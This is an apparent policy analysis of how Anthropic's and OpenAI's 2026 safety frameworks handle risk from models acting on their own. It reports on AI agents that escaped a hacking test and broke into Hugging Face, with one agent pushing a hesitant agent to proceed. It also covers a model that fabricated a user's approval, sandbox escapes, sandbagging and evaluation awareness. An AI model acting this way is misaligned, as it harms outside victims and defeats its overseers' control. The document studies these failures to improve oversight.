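Anthropic's threshold also has two alternatives. Either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, for a combined ninefold gain. To double that rate, AI would have to help deliver two normal years of progress in one year, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

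Research ability is a poor proxy for the kind of misconduct seen in 2026. An agent needs hacking skill, persistence and a willingness to ignore limits to break out of a test, but it does not need to be able to run a research programme. Anthropic's policy at the time required the company to make a detailed case about misalignment once a model crossed a research threshold called AI R&D-4. Anthropic decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it (Anthropic, 2026). An early version of the model had already broken into outside organisations' systems in January, but Anthropic did not discover this for months.

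The threshold was also hard to apply. Anthropic acknowledged that confidently ruling out that a model had reached it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting to establish that the model had reached the threshold. That was probably the right decision, and it suggests that a duty to examine misalignment should not depend only on a model's research ability.

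The duties attached to the stand-in may also address the wrong risk. When a model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, the framework calls for stronger security controls, which protect assets such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, but not for safeguards against misalignment. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed version 2's attention to misalignment during internal use but criticised its safeguards as inadequate and noted that only the cyber category triggers them.

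### Did the Hugging Face intrusion reach "Critical"?

OpenAI's rules for misuse and its rules for the model's own behavior are therefore closest in the cyber category. At the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model, and safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". The reason it gave in 2025 was that a model with High cyber ability and long-range autonomy might bypass sandboxing or monitoring, and so compromise OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. This resembles what happened in July 2026.

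GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model in the ExploitGym test, had a High rating, but this rating may not have obliged OpenAI to do anything about the test. The company could argue that an evaluation is not a deployment, and only a few staff used the research model behind most of the agents. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which is large-scale by most standards.

Outside experts said that the intrusion met the higher level, Critical, at which the framework requires a halt. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions.

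The first is that a model with tools can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", without human help. The intrusion falls short of this. The agents exploited some unknown flaws without human help, but they also relied on exposed credentials, and an attack on one company is weak evidence of what they could do to many critical systems.

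The experts' case is stronger under the second condition. A model meets it if, given only a high-level goal, it can plan and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from start to finish. OpenAI had asked the agents only to retrieve flags from test programs, and they chose Hugging Face as a target and planned the attack themselves. Their original goal was arguably less specific than the one the condition describes.

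It is more doubtful that the strategy was novel and the target hardened. Human hackers routinely use stolen credentials and stage attacks from other people's accounts, though it is harder to find a precedent for about 700 AI agents organising themselves through an improvised message board. OpenAI's High level already covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, and the intrusion easily fits that description. The choice between adding safeguards and halting development therefore depends on how well defended Hugging Face was and how original the agents' strategy was.

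Another difficulty is that the framework rates a single model, but many agents running on two different models carried out the attack. Some may have succeeded only because others had shared discoveries or given up their own tasks. A test of one agent working alone could show High ability while a group of the same agents achieved something closer to Critical.

OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model could do, so a model can be Critical before it has hurt anyone. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The intrusion caused no harm on that scale, but that does not settle whether the model was Critical.

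On the public evidence, the intrusion clearly shows High ability and arguably Critical ability. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. The same caution would have justified treating the July agents as possibly Critical until further tests showed otherwise.

OpenAI did not accept that reading. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, rated the company's earlier models High, "including GPT‑5.6‑Sol". The statement does not mention the rating of the internal research model that ran most of the agents. It was mainly about Astra, a then unreleased model that had played no part in the intrusion. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

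### What happened when Astra crossed the line

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra is the first model it has placed at the Critical level. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary account into one with full control. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president, as telling reporters that Astra could do such work across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

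The rating led OpenAI to act on misalignment as well as misuse. The company said severe cyber harm could come from malicious users or from unauthorised actions by the model itself, and that the second risk exists during development as well as after release. In this case, a threshold based on skill at cyberattacks also covered the model's own conduct, because that skill is dangerous whether a user or the model directs it.

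However, the threshold does not take into account how the model tends to behave. OpenAI defended the release of Astra partly with a test modelled on the July incident. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This evidence is relevant but does not affect the rating. A restrained model and a reckless one with the same skills would both be rated Critical, while a reckless model with slightly less skill would be rated only High.

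Astra was also the first real test of the instruction to "halt further development" until OpenAI had specified safeguards and security standards fit for a Critical model. OpenAI paused only some of its work. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Smaller-scale training continued. The large run restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical.

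OpenAI can argue that it followed the text as written. The duty to halt lasts only until the company has specified suitable standards, and OpenAI had described new ones on 18 August, before it made the final determination. But it had known since 6 August that Astra might be Critical. A halt that starts only once the company is certain, and ends when the company approves its own standards, may never stop anything. OpenAI did pause some work, and says the pauses were costly, but they amounted to a partial slowdown, and the company decided their scope and length.

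In 2025 OpenAI had also said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework when it rated Astra, and it seems to have used the old text, since it applied the same two conditions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stated reason for the rewrite was that models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels imagined in the document, much of which dated from 2023. The company also stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

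OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the company plans to revise its framework. The revised framework is meant to bring together monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, and to account for the environments in which models operate. OpenAI already has one rule that works differently from the High and Critical thresholds, which requires its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

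That rule is simple to apply because it compares a new model with one OpenAI already knows. It takes effect before release and doesn't require proof that the model has a particular dangerous skill. It would have applied to at least the Sol agents in July. Its weakness is that it is a company practice that OpenAI can change, though OpenAI can change the framework too.

Later statements continue in this direction. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear power industries use. OpenAI was working on a framework to codify this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal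 deployment and external deployment. If the final framework keeps this structure, the stage a model has reached will matter as much as how capable it is.

### How promises to pause became conditional

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, contained the best-known promise to pause development and deployment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the policy tied each level of capability to a set of protections. Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

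Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". Its reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

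Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change, Karnofsky (2026) expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". But the old promise was weaker than many readers had assumed because, as Karnofsky pointed out, Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

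Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay. If it has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. "Highly capable" means past the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that had repeatedly broken out of its tests but could not yet replace Anthropic's researchers would not trigger this promise. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, and version 3.1 states explicitly that it remains free to do so.

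Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to lower its own requirements in a field if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability in that field and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

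Both arguments from competition are stronger for misuse than for a model that acts against its developer. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unguarded model, one more company's refusal to help may save few lives. This reasoning does not apply to containment, because a rival's badly isolated test does not reduce the harm from a company's own. Two laboratories with weak sandboxes can cause twice as many break-ins as one. Anthropic's broader worry, that careful developers would fall behind, still applies to a long halt in all development, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse to commit to a short halt in testing while engineers repair a sandbox. Both companies stopped some or all of their cyber evaluations after the 2026 incidents, which suggests that they could have promised this in advance.

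By late 2026 the leading developers were slowing down in places but still refusing to commit to stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for moving slowly enough to develop AI safely, with legislation setting the pace. He also disclosed in the essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

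Earlier that month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, had condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The pause on general release addresses only part of that concern. It keeps a new model away from the public, including people who might misuse it, but does not by itself stop Anthropic from training the model, using it internally or putting it through the kind of test in which Claude broke into other organisations.

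## Which misuse evaluations also measure the risk from the model itself?

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer typically tests how well it can hack, how much it could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and how much technical work it can do on its own. These are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do when it tries. Hacking tests also help assess the risk from a model that acts against its developer, because the skill is the same whoever directs it. Weapons tests are much less useful for this, and tests of autonomous work fall in between.

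None of these tests measures whether a model would try something forbidden. To find that out, developers need propensity evaluations, which test the model's tendencies.

| Test | What it shows about misuse | What it shows about a model acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability tests | Which attacks a user could launch with the model | A lot: which attacks the model could launch itself |
| CBRN uplift studies | How much the model helps a person make a weapon | Little: the result depends on the person |
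| Autonomy and AI research tests | How much work a user could hand over | Something: whether the model can sustain a long project |
| Propensity evaluations and alignment audits | How readily the model goes along with harmful requests | A lot about common misbehaviour, little about rare misbehaviour |
| Company risk reports | Whether safeguards match the model's abilities | An overall judgment from tests, incidents and monitoring |

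### Hacking tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is a detailed recent example. A system card reports a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic ran the cyber tests with safeguards off. In one test, the model received a set of crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in Firefox, and had to turn one into an attack that copied a secret file. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so the success rate would be lower against the version of Firefox that people use.

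Other tests come closer to a model choosing its own way into a system. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 roughly 830 entry points into fully patched open-source programs, with no hint of where a flaw might be. The model achieved the top result, taking control of how the program runs, on 17 of them, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

Anthropic's runs of ExploitBench show how much Mythos 5.1 depends on encouragement, which a model acting alone would not get. The test uses flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. In some runs, Anthropic let the model make one uninterrupted attempt. In others, it told the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. The encouragement raised the average only from 11.8 to 12.6 of the 16 steps towards a full attack, so the model evidently needs little of it.

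Scoring that suits a misuse evaluation can discard evidence of risk from the model itself. When Anthropic ran ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face intrusion, a judge model rejected any flag that the agent had obtained without using the specified flaw. That makes sense for measuring a particular skill, but a success by a forbidden route may be the most useful result for someone studying the model's own conduct, and a developer that keeps only the score loses it. In Anthropic's runs, the judge was also the same model as the one under test.

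None of these tests requires the model to avoid detection. Any attacker would usually want to do so, and a model working inside its developer's systems would need to do so to cause lasting damage. Anthropic tests this ability separately by instructing a model to complete a harmful side task while another model monitors it for suspicious behaviour.

### Weapons tests

An uplift study measures what a person and a model can do together. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. Anthropic considered its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for this judgment and also relied on reports from expert and non-expert testers.

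Those testers found that the model went along with whatever approach the user suggested, so weak questions got weak answers. When it went beyond the published literature, people needed their own expertise to separate its promising ideas from its speculation. These findings matter a great deal for judging the risk from a would-be terrorist with a laboratory. They are much less useful for judging the risk from a model with no user, which would first have to find someone to do the physical work, because an uplift study does not test whether it could.

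Some of these weaknesses would still limit a model acting on its own. For example, Mythos 5.1 overlooked how errors accumulate over a long programme and made plans that ignored limits on staff and laboratory space. But a model can escape its sandbox without knowing any biology, so a reassuring result on a weapons evaluation is no evidence that it will stay inside.

Developers have also put far more work into measuring dangerous knowledge than into measuring dangerous tendencies. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a programming model, compares the model's scores on three biology tests with those of other models and human experts. On one of these, a test of practical virology, the experts scored 22% and the best comparison model scored 40.7%. The report includes only one test of tendencies, which it describes as an initial step. That test checks whether the model's statements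 contradict its knowledge.

### Tests of autonomy and AI research

A model that could do an AI company's research would also be able to navigate the company's systems. Anthropic's CoBench measures a closely related ability by giving a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and asking it to diagnose problems that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. The ability to diagnose faults in the developer's infrastructure would help a model interfere with that infrastructure, though a model scoring well below 85% may also be able to do so.

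METR tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic over ten working days. It found the model especially strong on tasks with clear and frequent feedback, such as a contest to train a small language model quickly, but below expert level on open-ended research. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This is reassuring about runaway AI research but less so about containment, because a model trying to break out of a sandbox also gets clear feedback when it tests whether it can connect to the internet.

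The same observation can lower the estimate of one risk and raise the estimate of another. Anthropic's staff found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes ignored key instructions, exaggerated how complete its work was and stated guesses as facts. In the research evaluation, these faults helped to show that the model could not replace a human researcher, which supported a lower estimate of risk. But ignoring instructions is a reason to give a higher estimate of the risk that the model will exceed its limits.

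These tests are also becoming less informative. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so the company did not run those tasks on Mythos 5.1. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic based its judgment of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. A survey may well be better than a test that every model passes, but it gives an outside regulator little to check.

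### Testing what a model tends to do

Similarly skilled models can have very different tendencies. *VirtualCrime* (2026), which had models play attackers in a simulated world, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost equally good at carrying out their actions but differed widely in their propensity to do harm. Both often refused when interrogated afterwards, so asking them about their conduct would not have distinguished them.

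A better method is to give the model an opportunity to misbehave and watch what it does. During training, Anthropic noticed that some exercises had rewarded Claude for guessing passwords. It then built a test in which a model had to do a task on a computer but reached a login screen without credentials. Every Claude model tried to guess the password in every run, and in about 20% of runs Mythos 5.1 did something more serious to the test machine. Guessing a common password takes almost no skill, so a test of hacking skill would not have revealed this behavior.

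Testing for subtler misbehaviour requires a more elaborate scenario. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe high-stakes simulations in which frontier models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The mislabelling bears directly on safety testing because developers now rely on models to grade other models' transcripts.

An alignment audit combines many such scenarios. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote about 2,100 scenarios, mostly by hand, and ran about 4,100 sessions. In each session, an investigator model played the other parts, such as the user, and could give Mythos 5.1 real tools on an isolated computer. Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, then judged the behaviour on several dozen scales.

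After the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic added audit scales for attempts to escape the sandbox and for dangerous actions by a model that has concluded its surroundings are not real. It found that impossible tasks led models to try to escape, though none succeeded during the audit. Mythos 5.1 tried about as often as Opus 5 and significantly less often than Mythos 5. The audit is useful for comparisons like these, but Anthropic warns that the scores are often hard to interpret in absolute terms because they depend on which scenarios its staff chose to write.

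Anthropic also lists seven potential blind spots in the audit, including three that were features of the Hugging Face intrusion: very long runs, groups of agents working together and impossible tasks. An outside partner caught something that Anthropic's own tests had missed. In one of thousands of trials, Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, used a flaw in the partner's sandbox to read files it should not have seen. When the partner searched older records, it found that Fable 5 had done the same. The incident was minor and the model made no attempt to hide it, but a test with a few hundred trials could easily have missed it.

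### How many clean trials are enough?

Rare misbehaviour matters because companies run their models so often. Consider an invented example. A developer runs a model one million times a month inside the company, and in 1 run in 100,000 the model attempts something forbidden. Of these attempts, 60% succeed, and the company's monitors fail to detect 20% of the successes. The number of undetected successes each month is

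1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 1.2.

This is Bouke's formula with one more factor, the chance of going unnoticed. Capability evaluations help to estimate the 60%. Estimating the 20% requires tests of the monitors, and estimating the 1 in 100,000 requires evidence about propensity. In this example, that last number determines whether the system causes an incident every month or is nearly harmless.

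This number is hard to measure. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, the developer needs this chance to fall to 5%, which takes about 300,000 clean trials. At that confidence level, the required number of trials is roughly three divided by the rate.

By the same arithmetic, an audit of 4,100 sessions in which a behaviour never appeared would rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,400. At that rate, the invented company would have about 88 undetected successes a month. The audit's scenarios are designed to provoke misbehaviour, and ordinary work mostly does not provoke it, so a clean audit should count for more than this comparison suggests, but nobody knows how much more. Anthropic concedes that for some behaviours "no feasible number of investigations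 could characterize them well" and regards this as an inherent limitation of behavioural tests.

Real use provides much larger samples. Anthropic monitored its own staff's work with Fable 5.1 and found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. In one case, the model needed a user's explicit approval before deleting something, so it made up a quotation from the user. Monitoring shows how the model behaves in real work, which no audit can do. But it counts only what the monitor detects, and only after the company has started using the model.

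An average can also mislead. The runs in the example are independent, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face recruited one another. When that happens, a company might see no attempts for a year and then hundreds in a day.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If this changes its behaviour, the bound from even 300,000 clean trials does not apply to real use.

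Models are now fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the same company's older models.

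Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their scores are closer to an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. They also did not measure whether recognising a test changes what a model does. Anthropic has looked for signs of such recognition inside its models, using a tool that translates their internal activity into words. In one simulated conversation, an early version of Mythos 5.1 supported a user who had become dependent on it over many months of simulated time, and behaved well throughout. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the tool described the model's internal state as representing "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated".

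Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the new model's audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means that the internal evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. But cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of the resulting change in the model's behaviour.

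A model might behave better in a test in order to pass, which would make it look safer than it is. Or it might behave worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real. In Anthropic's readouts, Mythos 5.1 sometimes took an unauthorised action while apparently thinking that the environment was fake. A developer who does not know which effect is stronger does not know whether to adjust the score up or down.

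Some evidence suggests that the effect is small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that awareness a model expresses in words has only a limited effect on its behaviour. It also cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who compared how models comply when they think they are observed and when they don't, and found a gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models. These results are reassuring for measurements of common behaviour but settle very little about rare behaviour, because a gap of 1% is a thousand times the rate of forbidden attempts in the invented example. A model with a gap below 1% could still misbehave far too often in real use.

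A model might also misbehave deliberately but so rarely that a test of ordinary size would miss it. Anthropic tested whether its models could keep to a chosen low rate and found that none could without help from the prompt. Rare misbehaviour in current Claude models is therefore more likely to come from unusual circumstances than from this strategy.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging can make capability evaluations unreliable, including those built for misuse. If a model hid its skill at hacking, both a criminal user and the model itself would look less dangerous than they are.

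*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether experts could detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform under certain conditions. A second team questioned the models, examined their internal workings and trained them further, but could not reliably tell which ones were sandbagging.

Further training on a single correct demonstration of the task did consistently restore the sandbagging models to full performance. However, it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. This is a problem for anyone trying to detect deception, but less of one for a regulator who only wants to know what the model can do and could use the higher score. The sandbagging models in this experiment had learned to underperform on instruction, and a model that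 came to do so by itself might be harder to retrain.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had a model review 500 transcripts from biology and chemistry tests and 300 from cyber tests. None scored more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. The sample is small compared with the previous example's but probably large enough, because a model has to underperform often to lower its test score much. The auditing game gives some reason to doubt that a reader of transcripts would recognise skilful sandbagging, which is a bigger weakness than the sample size.

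*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. On this evidence, that seems right. A developer can usually estimate a capability better by trying harder to elicit it, but trying harder to provoke a harmful behaviour may only make it more obvious to the model that it is being tested.

### Company risk reports

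Since no single test is enough, developers have started to argue from all the evidence together. An early example is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025). They judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's deployed models taking misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They also noted that Anthropic's safety policy had until then come into force mainly to deal with human misuse.

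In April 2026 Anthropic judged the risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for its earlier models. In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but had become less certain of them. The company became more worried because of what its models had done to outside organisations, rather than because of a result in one of its planned tests.

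A company-wide report can cover models that a release-based test would miss. The August report discusses an internal model, apparently more powerful than Mythos, that Anthropic does not plan to release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of misalignment risk from the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally over one month. Drawing on that work, METR argued in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for this kind of risk than assessments of one model at its public release.

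That seems correct, because a model can act against its developer on any day the developer runs it. But a rating such as "low" cannot replace the 1 in 100,000 in the example, because it is not a rate. Two careful readers could also accept all of Anthropic's evidence and choose different ratings.

### Is a weak model safe whatever it wants?

Some of this testing may be unnecessary. If a model is too weak to do serious harm, its tendencies hardly matter, because an attempt with no chance of success adds nothing to the total risk. The developer can then skip the difficult task of measuring those tendencies. This reasoning justified relying on capability tests alone for early models.

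It still holds in part for current models. Anthropic's evidence suggests that Mythos 5.1 could not develop a novel biological weapon even with a person's help, let alone without it. Sustained sabotage of an AI company also appeared beyond the models' abilities this spring. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) reports that David Rein, a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses, found several that a model could exploit. But the models of the time were too bad at key parts of the process to cause meaningful damage.

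The argument no longer works for break-ins at outside companies, because models have already carried them out. It is also getting weaker for sabotage. When Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to complete harmful side tasks in realistic software environments without alerting a monitor, it succeeded more often than any model the company had previously released. Most attempts still failed or set off the monitor, and a stronger monitor that Anthropic had recently started using offset some of the gain.

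A model's weakness can also be temporary. *VirtualCrime* warns that choosing a model because it scores low on dangerous tasks does not change its propensities, and that more training or better software around the model could bring them out. A developer who relies on a model's weakness would have to repeat the capability tests after each such change and be confident that the model was not sandbagging.

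## Do safeguards against malicious users restrain the model itself?

When a model is capable enough to do harm, its developer has to rely on safeguards. Misuse rules typically call for five kinds: training the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers that check user inputs and model outputs, identity checks and bans, staged access, and protection of the model's weights against theft. Monitoring of the kind classifiers do is the most useful of these against a model that acts against its developer, provided the developer also monitors the model's work inside the company, while identity checks help very little.

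OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* treats misuse and misalignment separately. To show that malicious users cannot cause severe harm, OpenAI can argue that the model won't give them the help they need, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. To show that the model itself won't cause severe harm, OpenAI can argue that it is unable to act alone, has sound values, follows instructions, works under effective oversight, or has no means of causing harm from where it runs. OpenAI notes that refusals and usage monitoring can also limit a misaligned model, but it doesn't say the same of vetting users, since a model can misbehave even when its user is trustworthy.

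| Safeguard | Whom it targets | Where it usually operates | Effect on a model inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Users who ask for harmful help | In the model, though developers weaken them for tests | Partial: the model has to reject its own idea |
| Input and output classifiers | Users who get past the refusals | On customers' traffic | Potentially large, but developers switch them off for hacking tests |
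| Identity checks and bans | Criminals and repeat abusers | On customers' accounts | Almost none: the user is the developer |
| Staged access | Untrustworthy outsiders | At release | Little: internal testing comes before the first stage |
| Weight protection | Spies, thieves and dishonest employees | Around the stored weights and the company network | Partial: it hinders a model from copying itself out, but not from abusing access it already has |

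### Refusing without a harmful request

A trained refusal is part of the model, so it stays with the model wherever it runs. But OpenAI's framework calls for capability tests on a version that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. This is sensible for estimating misuse, but it means the most dangerous tests use the models least likely to refuse. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models that attacked Hugging Face had reduced cyber refusals for this reason.

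Full refusals might not have prevented the attack either. A refusal is a response to a request, and OpenAI's request to break into a test program was legitimate. The agents themselves came up with the idea of attacking Hugging Face.

The few agents that had qualms sometimes acted despite them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one that hesitated because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent took this as authorisation and went ahead.

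Developers usually test refusals with jailbreaks, in which a user tricks or talks the model into helping. In this case the pressure came from another agent. OpenAI is now building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and reward them for stopping safely when a task is broken. This training may help more than refusals do, because it doesn't depend on anyone making a harmful request.

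### Would the production safeguards have stopped the attack?

OpenAI says the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the agents' activity. The claim covers several systems, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

The incident is least informative about the classifiers that look for dangerous cyber work. According to OpenAI's technical report, these would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. But ExploitGym's tasks require working attacks, so the classifiers would presumably also have flagged an agent that followed the rules. OpenAI had switched them off because they would have made the test impossible, which would also have prevented the break-in.

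OpenAI's auto-review system is more relevant, because a second model checks actions that need extra permissions before they run and can flag them even if the user has done nothing wrong. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is decent evidence that monitoring can catch both malicious users and misbehaving models, since using a stolen password is a warning sign whether a person or a model does it.

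However, all this evidence comes from OpenAI, which was looking back at an attack it already understood. METR's investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The estimate about reasoning applies to the monitor OpenAI had in late August. By then OpenAI had used the incident to make it better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the July version might have done worse.

The evidence also doesn't show that the safeguards would have been running. Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents, which it considered its riskiest work, but it did not run those monitors on the evaluations that led to the attack. A regulator who knew only that OpenAI had effective monitoring would not have known that the company didn't use it when testing its most capable models at hacking.

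Evaluators who need to measure a model's full ability have a good reason to switch off a filter that blocks hacking. They have only a weak reason to go without a monitor that looks for activity outside the test, because it need not affect the score of an agent that follows the rules. Anthropic's classifier for escape attempts works roughly this way.

Cost is a more practical obstacle. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. A company under pressure to save money could be tempted to skip some tests.

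OpenAI has since committed to wider monitoring. Besides its rule for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity that triggered it. It is also developing a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds, and clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

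Rules on when to stop a test may matter more than better detection. A presumption in favour of pausing might have changed the 27 June decision to let the test continue.

### Vetting users when the developer is the user

Identity checks and bans can keep a known criminal from using a commercial model. In July the user was OpenAI, so there was no customer to screen out or ban.

During the clean-up, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created for themselves. By 19 July the agents could also forge new administrator credentials, so deleting their accounts would not have kept them out for long. At Hugging Face they began with real users' credentials, so an identity check on the victim's side was no great obstacle, as would have been true for a human hacker with the same credentials.

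Under staged access, a developer gives a new model to a few trusted partners, then widens access as it learns how people use the model. This leaves a gap because the developer's own tests come earlier and often involve the most permissive version.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives vetted security specialists more permissive models, follows the sensible principle that "the more powerful or permissive the capability, the stronger the vetting". The principle also applies to security commitments and monitoring. In July, OpenAI did nearly the opposite inside the company, running more permissive models with fewer safeguards than its customers' models had. Its rules for Astra are closer to the principle, because work on Astra or on cyber models must now meet its strictest security requirements, whether or not the model is on sale.

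### Security against an insider that isn't a person

Developers protect a model's weights because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The same protections make it harder for a model to copy itself out of the company. They do much less to stop a model that stays on the company's computers and abuses its access. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did not need to move their weights.

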